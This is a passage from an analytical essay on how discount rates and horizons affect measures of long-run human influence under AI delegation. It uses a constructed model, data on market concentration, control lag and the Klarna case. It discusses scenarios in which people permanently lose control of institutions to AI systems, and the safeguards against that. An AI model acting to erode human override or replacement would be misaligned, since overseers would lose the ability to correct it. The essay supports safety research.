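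Sahoo also reports that, in a simulation, common safeguards such as procedures for contesting AI decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years but do not prevent it. A simulation in a short workshop paper is weak evidence about real institutions. In the constructed society, the value of such a delay depends on the discount rate. If people are certain to lose control permanently after *T* years, delegation scores 0.5 + 0.4 × (1 − γ^T). At a discount rate of 5%, extending *T* from 20 to 35 years raises the score from 0.749, just below the score for retention, to 0.827. At 0.1%, the score rises only from 0.508 to 0.514. A patient evaluator would value the delay mainly for the chance to find a lasting solution.

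### From the model to measurable conditions

The number of outcomes people can currently choose from corresponds to the choice and income they have today. Household income and consumer spending are common measures of these, but both could rise while people's relative power falls.

Resources, such as land, energy and capital, mainly affect how many outcomes will be available later. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Ownership alone may not protect people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues cite Millidge's example of England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position at the start of the industrial revolution but lost power to entrepreneurs.

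Being able to override AI systems makes a lapse less likely, and being able to replace them makes recovery more likely. Possible indicators include the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount they spend without supervision, and the number of alternative suppliers. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies held 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025. They recommend introducing AI systems in small, reversible steps, with a fallback plan, so that an organisation can demote or "fire" a system that performs badly.

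The payment company Klarna is a small example of recovery. It slowed hiring for customer service after introducing an AI assistant that handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. According to Chin and colleagues, service later deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and the company committed to rehiring staff. This was presumably possible because enough people still knew how to do the work. A government that had relied on AI systems to draft its laws for forty years might find that no one was left who could draft them.

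*Institutional competence* determines whether the chance of recovery lasts. A direct test would check whether officials can still carry out essential tasks without AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough indicator of whether people can still understand it. *Survival* determines what happens if the chance of recovery lapses. With uniform goals, extinction and a comfortable life without influence both score 0.5, so the measure can distinguish them only if goals give extinction a lower reward.

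The next table gives the effect of changing one condition at a time on delegation's score:

| Condition | Change to the model | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 5% | ρ = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present choice and income | 19 outcomes instead of 9 | +0.005 | +0.030 | +0.042 | +0.048 |
| Resources | 19 outcomes, but only after 30 years | +0.003 | +0.014 | +0.007 | +0.000 |
| Ability to override AI | 0.5% chance of a lapse instead of 1% | +0.030 | +0.060 | +0.030 | +0.009 |
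| Ability to replace AI | 2% yearly chance of recovery | +0.235 | +0.071 | +0.017 | +0.002 |
| Ability to replace AI, with declining institutional competence | Same, plus a 2% yearly chance of losing the ability to recover | +0.029 | +0.041 | +0.013 | +0.002 |
| Survival | A lapse means extinction, worth 0 for every goal | −0.455 | −0.200 | −0.083 | −0.024 |

The sizes of the changes are arbitrary, so how each effect varies with the discount rate is more informative than how the conditions compare at a single rate. At 20%, where the effective horizon is six years, present choice is the only improvement that makes much difference. Even extinction lowers the score by only 0.024, because it is unlikely to happen within that time. At 5%, present choice is still the most valuable improvement, but safeguards against a lapse are nearly as valuable.

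Resources that become useful after thirty years and safeguards against a lapse have their largest effects at a discount rate of 1.5%. Their benefits come too late to count for much at higher rates. At lower rates, most of the weight falls on years after control has lapsed, so delaying the lapse or adding options before it changes little.

At a discount rate of 0.1%, survival and the ability to recover dominate. Institutional competence also matters most at this rate, because a 2% yearly chance of losing the ability to recover removes almost nine tenths of the benefit of having it. A patient evaluator who looked only at whether people could replace their AI systems today would miss this risk.

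### Goals limited to near-term consumption

The ranking also depends on what people want. Suppose every goal concerns only what people consume over the next ten years. People are at least 91% likely to have control in each of those years. With the ten years weighted equally, their average reward is 0.88 under delegation and 0.75 under retention. Delegation then scores higher at every discount rate, because a lower rate only adds weight to later years, when nothing affects the goal.

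The same is true if goals extend over any period up to 47 years. The expected reward under delegation first drops below 0.75 in year 48. If all years in the period count equally, retention scores higher only when people's goals cover more than 103 years.

A society will contain both short-term and long-term goals. If half of the possible goals concern only the next ten years and the rest have no time limit, the ranking reverses at a discount rate of about 1.39%, not far below the original 1.67%. The short-term goals have little influence because the first ten years carry little weight at low discount rates (1% of the total at ρ = 0.1%). An evaluator who thinks this neglects people who care only about the near future might rescale the rewards so that both types of goal count equally. The reversal then occurs at about 0.42%. The discount rate therefore affects how much each goal, as well as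 each year, contributes to the score.

The ranking also depends on how much people can consume after a lapse. In relative disempowerment, AI-run institutions might keep supplying people with most of what they want to consume. If the average reward after a lapse is 0.7 instead of 0.5, the ranking reverses at a discount rate of 0.33%. If it is 0.75 or more, delegation scores at least as high as retention at every rate. If a lapse means extinction, and extinction has a reward of 0 under every goal, retention scores higher at all rates below 5%.

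A high score after a lapse would reflect comfort rather than control. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* raises this objection to POWER. An evaluator could measure influence separately by subtracting what people would receive regardless of their choices. Under delegation, this leaves an advantage of 0.4 in each year with control and zero after a lapse, provided that the available outcomes are equally good on average. Retention gives 0.25 every year. The ranking again reverses at a discount rate of 1.67%, however comfortable people are after losing control.

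POWER also takes people's goals as given, while Chin and colleagues count the ability to set and reset goals as part of control. They cite a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes, and the shift persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. If AI systems similarly led people to care more about near-term consumption, an evaluator who updated the goal distribution would find delegation more attractive, even though people would have no new options and no safer control.

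## Choosing a horizon for long-run human influence

In the constructed society, delegation scores higher than retention at discount rates above about 1.67% a year and lower at rates below that. The numbers are hypothetical, but measuring people's long-run influence over a real society also requires choosing a rate. Philosophers and economists have argued about this choice for more than a century, mainly in connection with saving and, later, climate change. Their arguments concern welfare and consumption, so applying them to power takes an extra step.

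### Equal weight for later generations

One answer is to discount little or not at all. Henry Sidgwick wrote in *The Methods of Ethics* (1907 edition) that the time at which someone exists cannot affect the value of their happiness from a universal point of view. Frank Ramsey, in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928), called it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments. Neither discussed measures of power, but their reasoning seems to apply here too. If it matters that people can shape the institutions they live under, it should matter as much for someone born in 2126 as for someone born in 2026.

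The difficulty is that an undiscounted average, like POWER at γ = 1, ignores any loss that eventually ends. Suppose people lose control of their institutions today and regain it later. The table gives the cost of this temporary loss as a share of the cost of losing control forever:

| Length of the loss | Limit as ρ approaches 0 | ρ = 0.1% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0 | 0.5% | 7.2% | 13.7% |
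| 50 years | 0 | 4.9% | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 500 years | 0 | 39.3% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A fifty-year loss of influence has no effect on the undiscounted long-run average, even though many people would spend their whole adult lives without influence. At a 3% discount rate, the same loss counts for more than three quarters as much as a permanent one.

Someone who favors weighting all years equally could reply that the problem comes from averaging. Ramsey faced a related problem, because total enjoyment over an endless future is infinite. He instead added up the shortfalls from the highest attainable level, which he called "bliss". In the constructed society, control adds 0.4 to people's average reward each year. Losing control for fifty years therefore produces a total shortfall of 20, whether the loss begins now or in three centuries, and losing it permanently produces an infinite shortfall.

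Adding up shortfalls makes temporary losses count, but it also lets any permanent difference, however small, outweigh them. If giving up control for fifty years raised the reward in every later year by 0.001, the gain would make up for the loss after 20,000 years, and an evaluator who didn't discount would accept the trade. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the later gain would have to be about 0.02 a year, twenty times larger, to justify the same loss. Even a very low rate therefore limits how much an evaluator can ask people alive today to give up for the distant future, and how strict that limit should be is an ethical question.

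### Discounting only for extinction

Sidgwick gave equal weight to people whenever they live, but allowed later people to count for less because they might not exist. The *Stern Review* (2006), Nicholas Stern's report to the UK government on the economics of climate change, discounted future welfare for this reason. It set the rate of pure time preference (the part of the discount rate that depends only on the date) at 0.1% a year, which implies a roughly 10% chance that humanity goes extinct within a century.

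The same approach is attractive for a measure of power because it weights each year by the probability that anyone will be alive to exercise influence, without favouring earlier people over later ones. It also keeps the total finite.

William Nordhaus used a rate of 1.5% in *A Question of Balance* (2008), his study of climate policy. He chose his assumptions so that his model would match actual investment returns. In his view, money spent on climate protection should benefit later generations at least as much as the same money invested elsewhere. An outcome a century away keeps 90% of its weight at Stern's rate and 23% at Nordhaus's.

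In the constructed society, retention scores 0.75 at both rates, while delegation scores 0.54 at Stern's rate and 0.74 at Nordhaus's. Retention therefore scores higher at either rate, but its lead is large at Stern's and negligible at Nordhaus's.

Nordhaus's argument is weaker for power than for money. A government can invest money today and leave later generations a larger sum, which may compensate them for climate damage. Nobody can invest influence in this way. Wealth might help a later generation regain control of its institutions, but only if those institutions still respond to the people who hold that wealth.

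Both economists also add a second component to their discount rates because later people will probably be richer and gain less from extra consumption. A power measure usually shouldn't copy this component. Each additional option already adds less to the measure, so discounting for future abundance as well would count the same effect twice. For example, increasing the number of available outcomes from three to nine raises POWER by 0.15, while going from nine to 27 raises it by only 0.06.

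### Counting a danger once

An evaluator can include the chance of extinction either in the discount rate or in the model, as a yearly chance of entering a terminal state worth nothing. If the chance is the same whatever people do, both methods rank the options identically. Using both counts the risk twice, so with a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, an outcome a century away would have a weight of 0.82 instead of 0.90.

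If the chance of extinction depends on the decision under evaluation, the model should include that chance. Suppose AI systems offer people nine outcomes instead of three and never take control away from them, but raise the yearly chance of extinction from 0.1% to 0.3%. An evaluator who discounts both options at 0.1% compares average yearly rewards of 0.9 with the systems and 0.75 without them, and prefers the systems. But people would survive for an average of about 333 years with the systems and 1,000 years without them. The expected total reward is therefore 300 with the systems and 750 without, which reverses the ranking.

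A more serious mistake is to discount later influence because people might have lost control by then. The constructed society already includes this risk as a 1% yearly chance of a lapse, so discounting for it counts it twice. Adding that 1% to a discount rate of 0.1% raises the rate to 1.1% and delegation's score from 0.54 to 0.71.

The error grows as a lapse becomes more likely. At a 10% yearly chance of a lapse, delegation should score 0.50, but counting the risk twice gives 0.70. Under this method, the score never falls below 0.70, however likely a lapse is, because a higher risk also reduces the weight of the years in which people would suffer from the lapse.

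*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines a discount factor with a separate chance that the robot breaks down. This avoids counting the risk of breakdown twice as long as the discount factor reflects something else, such as impatience or the chance of extinction. Breakdown is a separate risk from extinction because people can outlive the robot and still have goals to pursue.

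### Shorter horizons for unreliable models

Nobody can forecast in detail how a society transformed by AI will work a century from now. One might therefore prefer a horizon of a few decades, over which forecasts are more reliable. Some research on reinforcement learning appears to support this, since an agent with a flawed model of its environment can sometimes do better by planning less far ahead.

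In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2024) studied agents that see only part of their situation. They generated 10,000 random environments with ten states each, then limited what the agent could see by making groups of states look the same to it. For each version they estimated the *Blackwell discount factor*, the value above which raising γ further doesn't change the best policy. This factor tended to fall as the agent saw less. An agent that could not tell any states apart gained nothing from looking beyond the next reward.

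They also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart. With accurate sensors, the agents with the highest discount factor, 0.98, did best. With moderate sensor noise, agents with shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise the agents failed to learn the task at any horizon.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *Optimal discounting for offline Input-Driven MDP*, derived an upper limit on the loss from planning with an inaccurate forecast of conditions that an agent cannot control, such as the number of patients arriving at a hospital during a pandemic. One part of the limit is proportional to the forecast's error multiplied by γ/(1−γ), which is 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99. Lowering γ reduces this part but increases another, which covers the rewards that a short-sighted agent neglects.

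In simulations, the best horizon became longer as the forecasts became more accurate. A second experiment added a zone with higher rewards to the pole-balancing task. In some versions the zone stayed on one side, while in others it switched sides on 90% of steps. The agents planned as if it never moved. Longer horizons helped when the zone stayed in place, but could lead to very poor results when it moved.

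These findings concern how to choose good policies. In both papers, Lefebvre and Durand define the loss from planning over a short horizon by evaluating the resulting policy over a long one. A short planning horizon can therefore help an agent achieve long-run aims, but this is no reason to care less about the long run. Measuring power with a low γ changes the aim, because it gives less weight to long-run outcomes.

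The results are more relevant if an AI system uses the measure to choose its actions, as Heitzig and Potham's robot would. A lower discount factor might protect the robot from errors in its world model. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* warns that inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. It suggests a different safeguard, limiting how strongly the robot favours the highest-scoring action. None of Lefebvre and Durand's experiments involved a measure of human power, so they do not establish which safeguard would work better.

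Suppose that, in the constructed society, the evaluator discounts at 0.5% and the true yearly chance of a lapse is 1%. Delegation then scores 0.63, which is worse than retention. But if the evaluator's model puts the chance at 0.1%, delegation appears to score 0.83. Shortening the horizon by raising the discount rate would not correct this mistake, because it would raise delegation's score further.

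Suppose instead that the model overestimates the chance, putting it at 3% when it is really 0.1%. Delegation is better at the evaluator's 0.5% rate, but its score under the model is only 0.56. Planning with a rate above 5% would lead to the right choice, but only because a short horizon favours delegation whether or not the model is right.

Modeling the uncertainty avoids this bias. If the evaluator considers a 0.1% chance and a 3% chance equally likely, delegation's expected score at a discount rate of 0.5% is 0.70, so retention is better. Forecast reliability is an empirical question, and the evaluator can account for it without giving later people less weight.

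### Averaging uncertain rates

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998) that an evaluator who is unsure which discount rate is right should average the discount factors instead of the rates. If 1% and 5% are equally likely, the discount factor for an outcome a century away is 0.370 at 1% and 0.008 at 5%. The average is 0.189, which corresponds to a constant rate of about 1.7%, well below the midpoint of 3%.

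| Years ahead | Average weight | Equivalent constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.971 | 2.96% |
| 30 | 0.487 | 2.43% |
| 100 | 0.189 | 1.68% |
| 300 | 0.025 | 1.23% |
| 1,000 | 0.00002 | 1.07% |

The equivalent rate falls with distance because the 5% rate gives distant outcomes almost no weight, so nearly all of the average comes from the 1% rate. The 2003 edition of the UK Treasury's *Green Book* gave uncertainty about the future as the main reason for a schedule of rates that declines from 3.5% to 1% over three centuries.

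Weitzman's method does not apply directly to POWER, because POWER rescales the weights to add up to 1 at every discount rate. In the constructed society, delegation scores 0.70 at 1% and 0.83 at 5%. Averaging these scores gives 0.77, which puts delegation ahead of retention, but averaging the discount factors before rescaling gives 0.72, which puts it behind. The discount factors add up to 100 at 1% and 20 at 5%, so the 1% rate gets five sixths of the weight in the second calculation.

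The right calculation depends on what the evaluator is uncertain about. If the two rates are possible extinction rates, averaging the discount factors is correct because it gives the probability that people survive to each date. A century of survival would then raise the evaluator's probability that the lower rate is correct from 50% to 98%.

If the rates represent rival ethical views, there is no such probability to calculate. Averaging the scores gives the two views equal influence, while averaging the factors favours the more patient view because it gives weight to more years. Surviving for a century is no evidence about which ethical view is right. An evaluator who still found both equally plausible in 2126 would again start with a rate near 3%, and might abandon a plan that looked best in 2026.

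Reporting several horizons avoids choosing between the two averages. When delegation scores higher at a 3% discount rate and retention scores higher at 0.1%, readers can see that under delegation people gain influence over the next few decades and lose it over the following centuries. A single averaged score would not show this change.

Reporting scores for several horizons leaves the decision open and could let each side quote the horizon it likes. Fixing the horizons before calculating the scores would make selective reporting harder. A reasonable set would include a horizon about as long as a working life and one limited only by the chance of extinction. If both give the same ranking, nobody needs to settle the ethical dispute. If they disagree, the discount rate at which the ranking reverses shows how patient someone must be to prefer each option.

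### Interrupted and permanent loss of control

Sienicki and Sienicki do not count a finite interruption of control as permanent disempowerment, however severe it is. They describe people's influence with two quantities. The first is how much meaningful influence people have at a given time, on a scale from 0 to 1. The second is the probability that they avoid losing it permanently, which includes cases where they lose it and later regain it.

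A single discounted score can be the same for a temporary loss of control and a risk of permanent loss. At a discount rate of 3%, losing control for fifty years and then regaining it lowers the score as much as a 77% chance of losing it permanently today. The people affected might see a great difference between the two, because their grandchildren will certainly have influence if the loss is temporary but probably won't if they face the 77% risk.

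Separate quantities still require a time limit. In the constructed society without recovery, people have a 37% chance of keeping control for a century and a 0.004% chance for a thousand years. Over an unlimited future, any constant yearly risk of permanent loss makes that loss certain. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise argue that such probabilities are uninformative without a time span and stated assumptions.

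They add that failing to recover by a particular date does not prove that a loss is permanent. Showing permanence requires evidence that recovery will remain out of reach, for example because nobody still has the necessary skills. A measure with a fixed thirty-year window gives the same result whether recovery comes in year 31 or never.

Whether people can recover their influence after a long interruption is an empirical question, but how much the interruption matters is an ethical question that depends on whether later generations' influence can make up for other people having lived without it. An evaluator who thinks it cannot should measure power separately for each generation, because later gains can offset earlier losses under any single discount rate.

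### When AI systems act faster than institutions

An AI system may make thousands of decisions in the time a parliament takes to pass one law. A modeller who shortens the time step to capture those decisions also has to raise the discount factor per step, γ. If γ stays at 0.99 with daily steps, a law that restores people's control after two years has less than 0.1% of the weight of an immediate change. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, it would have 97% of that weight.

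A model with long time steps can leave out much of what happens between human decisions. Suppose developers make a major change to deployed AI systems every month, and each change has a 0.1% chance of causing a permanent lapse. A model with yearly steps and one change per step gives a 0.1% yearly chance of a lapse, and the ranking of delegation and retention reverses at a discount rate of 0.17%. Including all twelve changes raises the yearly chance to 1.2% and the discount rate at which the ranking reverses to about 2.0%. The steps therefore need to be short enough to represent the AI systems' actions, even if people can respond in only a few of those steps.

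Sienicki and Sienicki compare the typical interval between major changes to AI systems with the time needed to assess those changes and respond adequately. They call it *control lag* when changes come faster than responses. A lag does not necessarily mean that control will fail, since existing restrictions may already cover a change, and developers can delay deployment until a response is ready. Both durations are measurable in principle, and government policy can alter them.

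The horizon and discount rate should be set in calendar years, even if AI systems come to make a century's worth of decisions in one year, because people still live and die in calendar time. A person who loses control of her pension for ten years loses ten years of control, however many decisions the software makes in that period. If more decisions make a permanent loss more likely, the modeller should raise the yearly probability of that loss and leave the discount rate unchanged.

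### Whether γ_h and γ_r should differ

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* uses two discount factors, γ_h for delays in attaining goals and γ_r for later human power. It classifies both as normative parameters and notes that they need not be equal. In the 2025 gridworld experiment, Heitzig and Potham set both to the same high value "to promote farsighted behavior", without explaining why they should match.

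There are good reasons to choose γ_r and γ_h separately. The argument for a high γ_r is that later people's influence should count equally, with an allowance for the risk of extinction. With yearly steps, Stern's rate would give a γ_r of about 0.999. The choice of γ_h depends on empirical facts about people's own lives. Someone may die before she attains a slow goal, or the goal may become irrelevant, and these risks could justify a lower value. But if the model already represents her death, lowering γ_h to account for it would again count the same risk twice.

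Setting γ_h too low would defeat the purpose of a long-run measure. Suppose a group wants to change its country's constitution and can do so with certainty, but only after thirty years. With yearly steps, the recommended exponent of 2 and γ_h = 0.9, this goal contributes 0.2% as much to a person's power as an immediate one. The figure rises to 55% at γ_h = 0.99 and 94% at 0.999. With γ_h = 0.9 and γ_r = 0.999, a society could score well for centuries because its members could always satisfy their immediate wants, even if they could not change how their institutions worked.

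A measure of influence over the direction of society therefore needs high values for both γ_h and γ_r. A measure of everyday freedom could use a lower γ_h and keep γ_r high.

Surveys and experiments could show how much people discount delays to their own goals. An evaluator would still have to decide whether γ_h should reflect that impatience. Using the same impatience to set γ_r would be harder to defend, because it would apply how people feel about waiting for their own goals to the influence of people not yet born.
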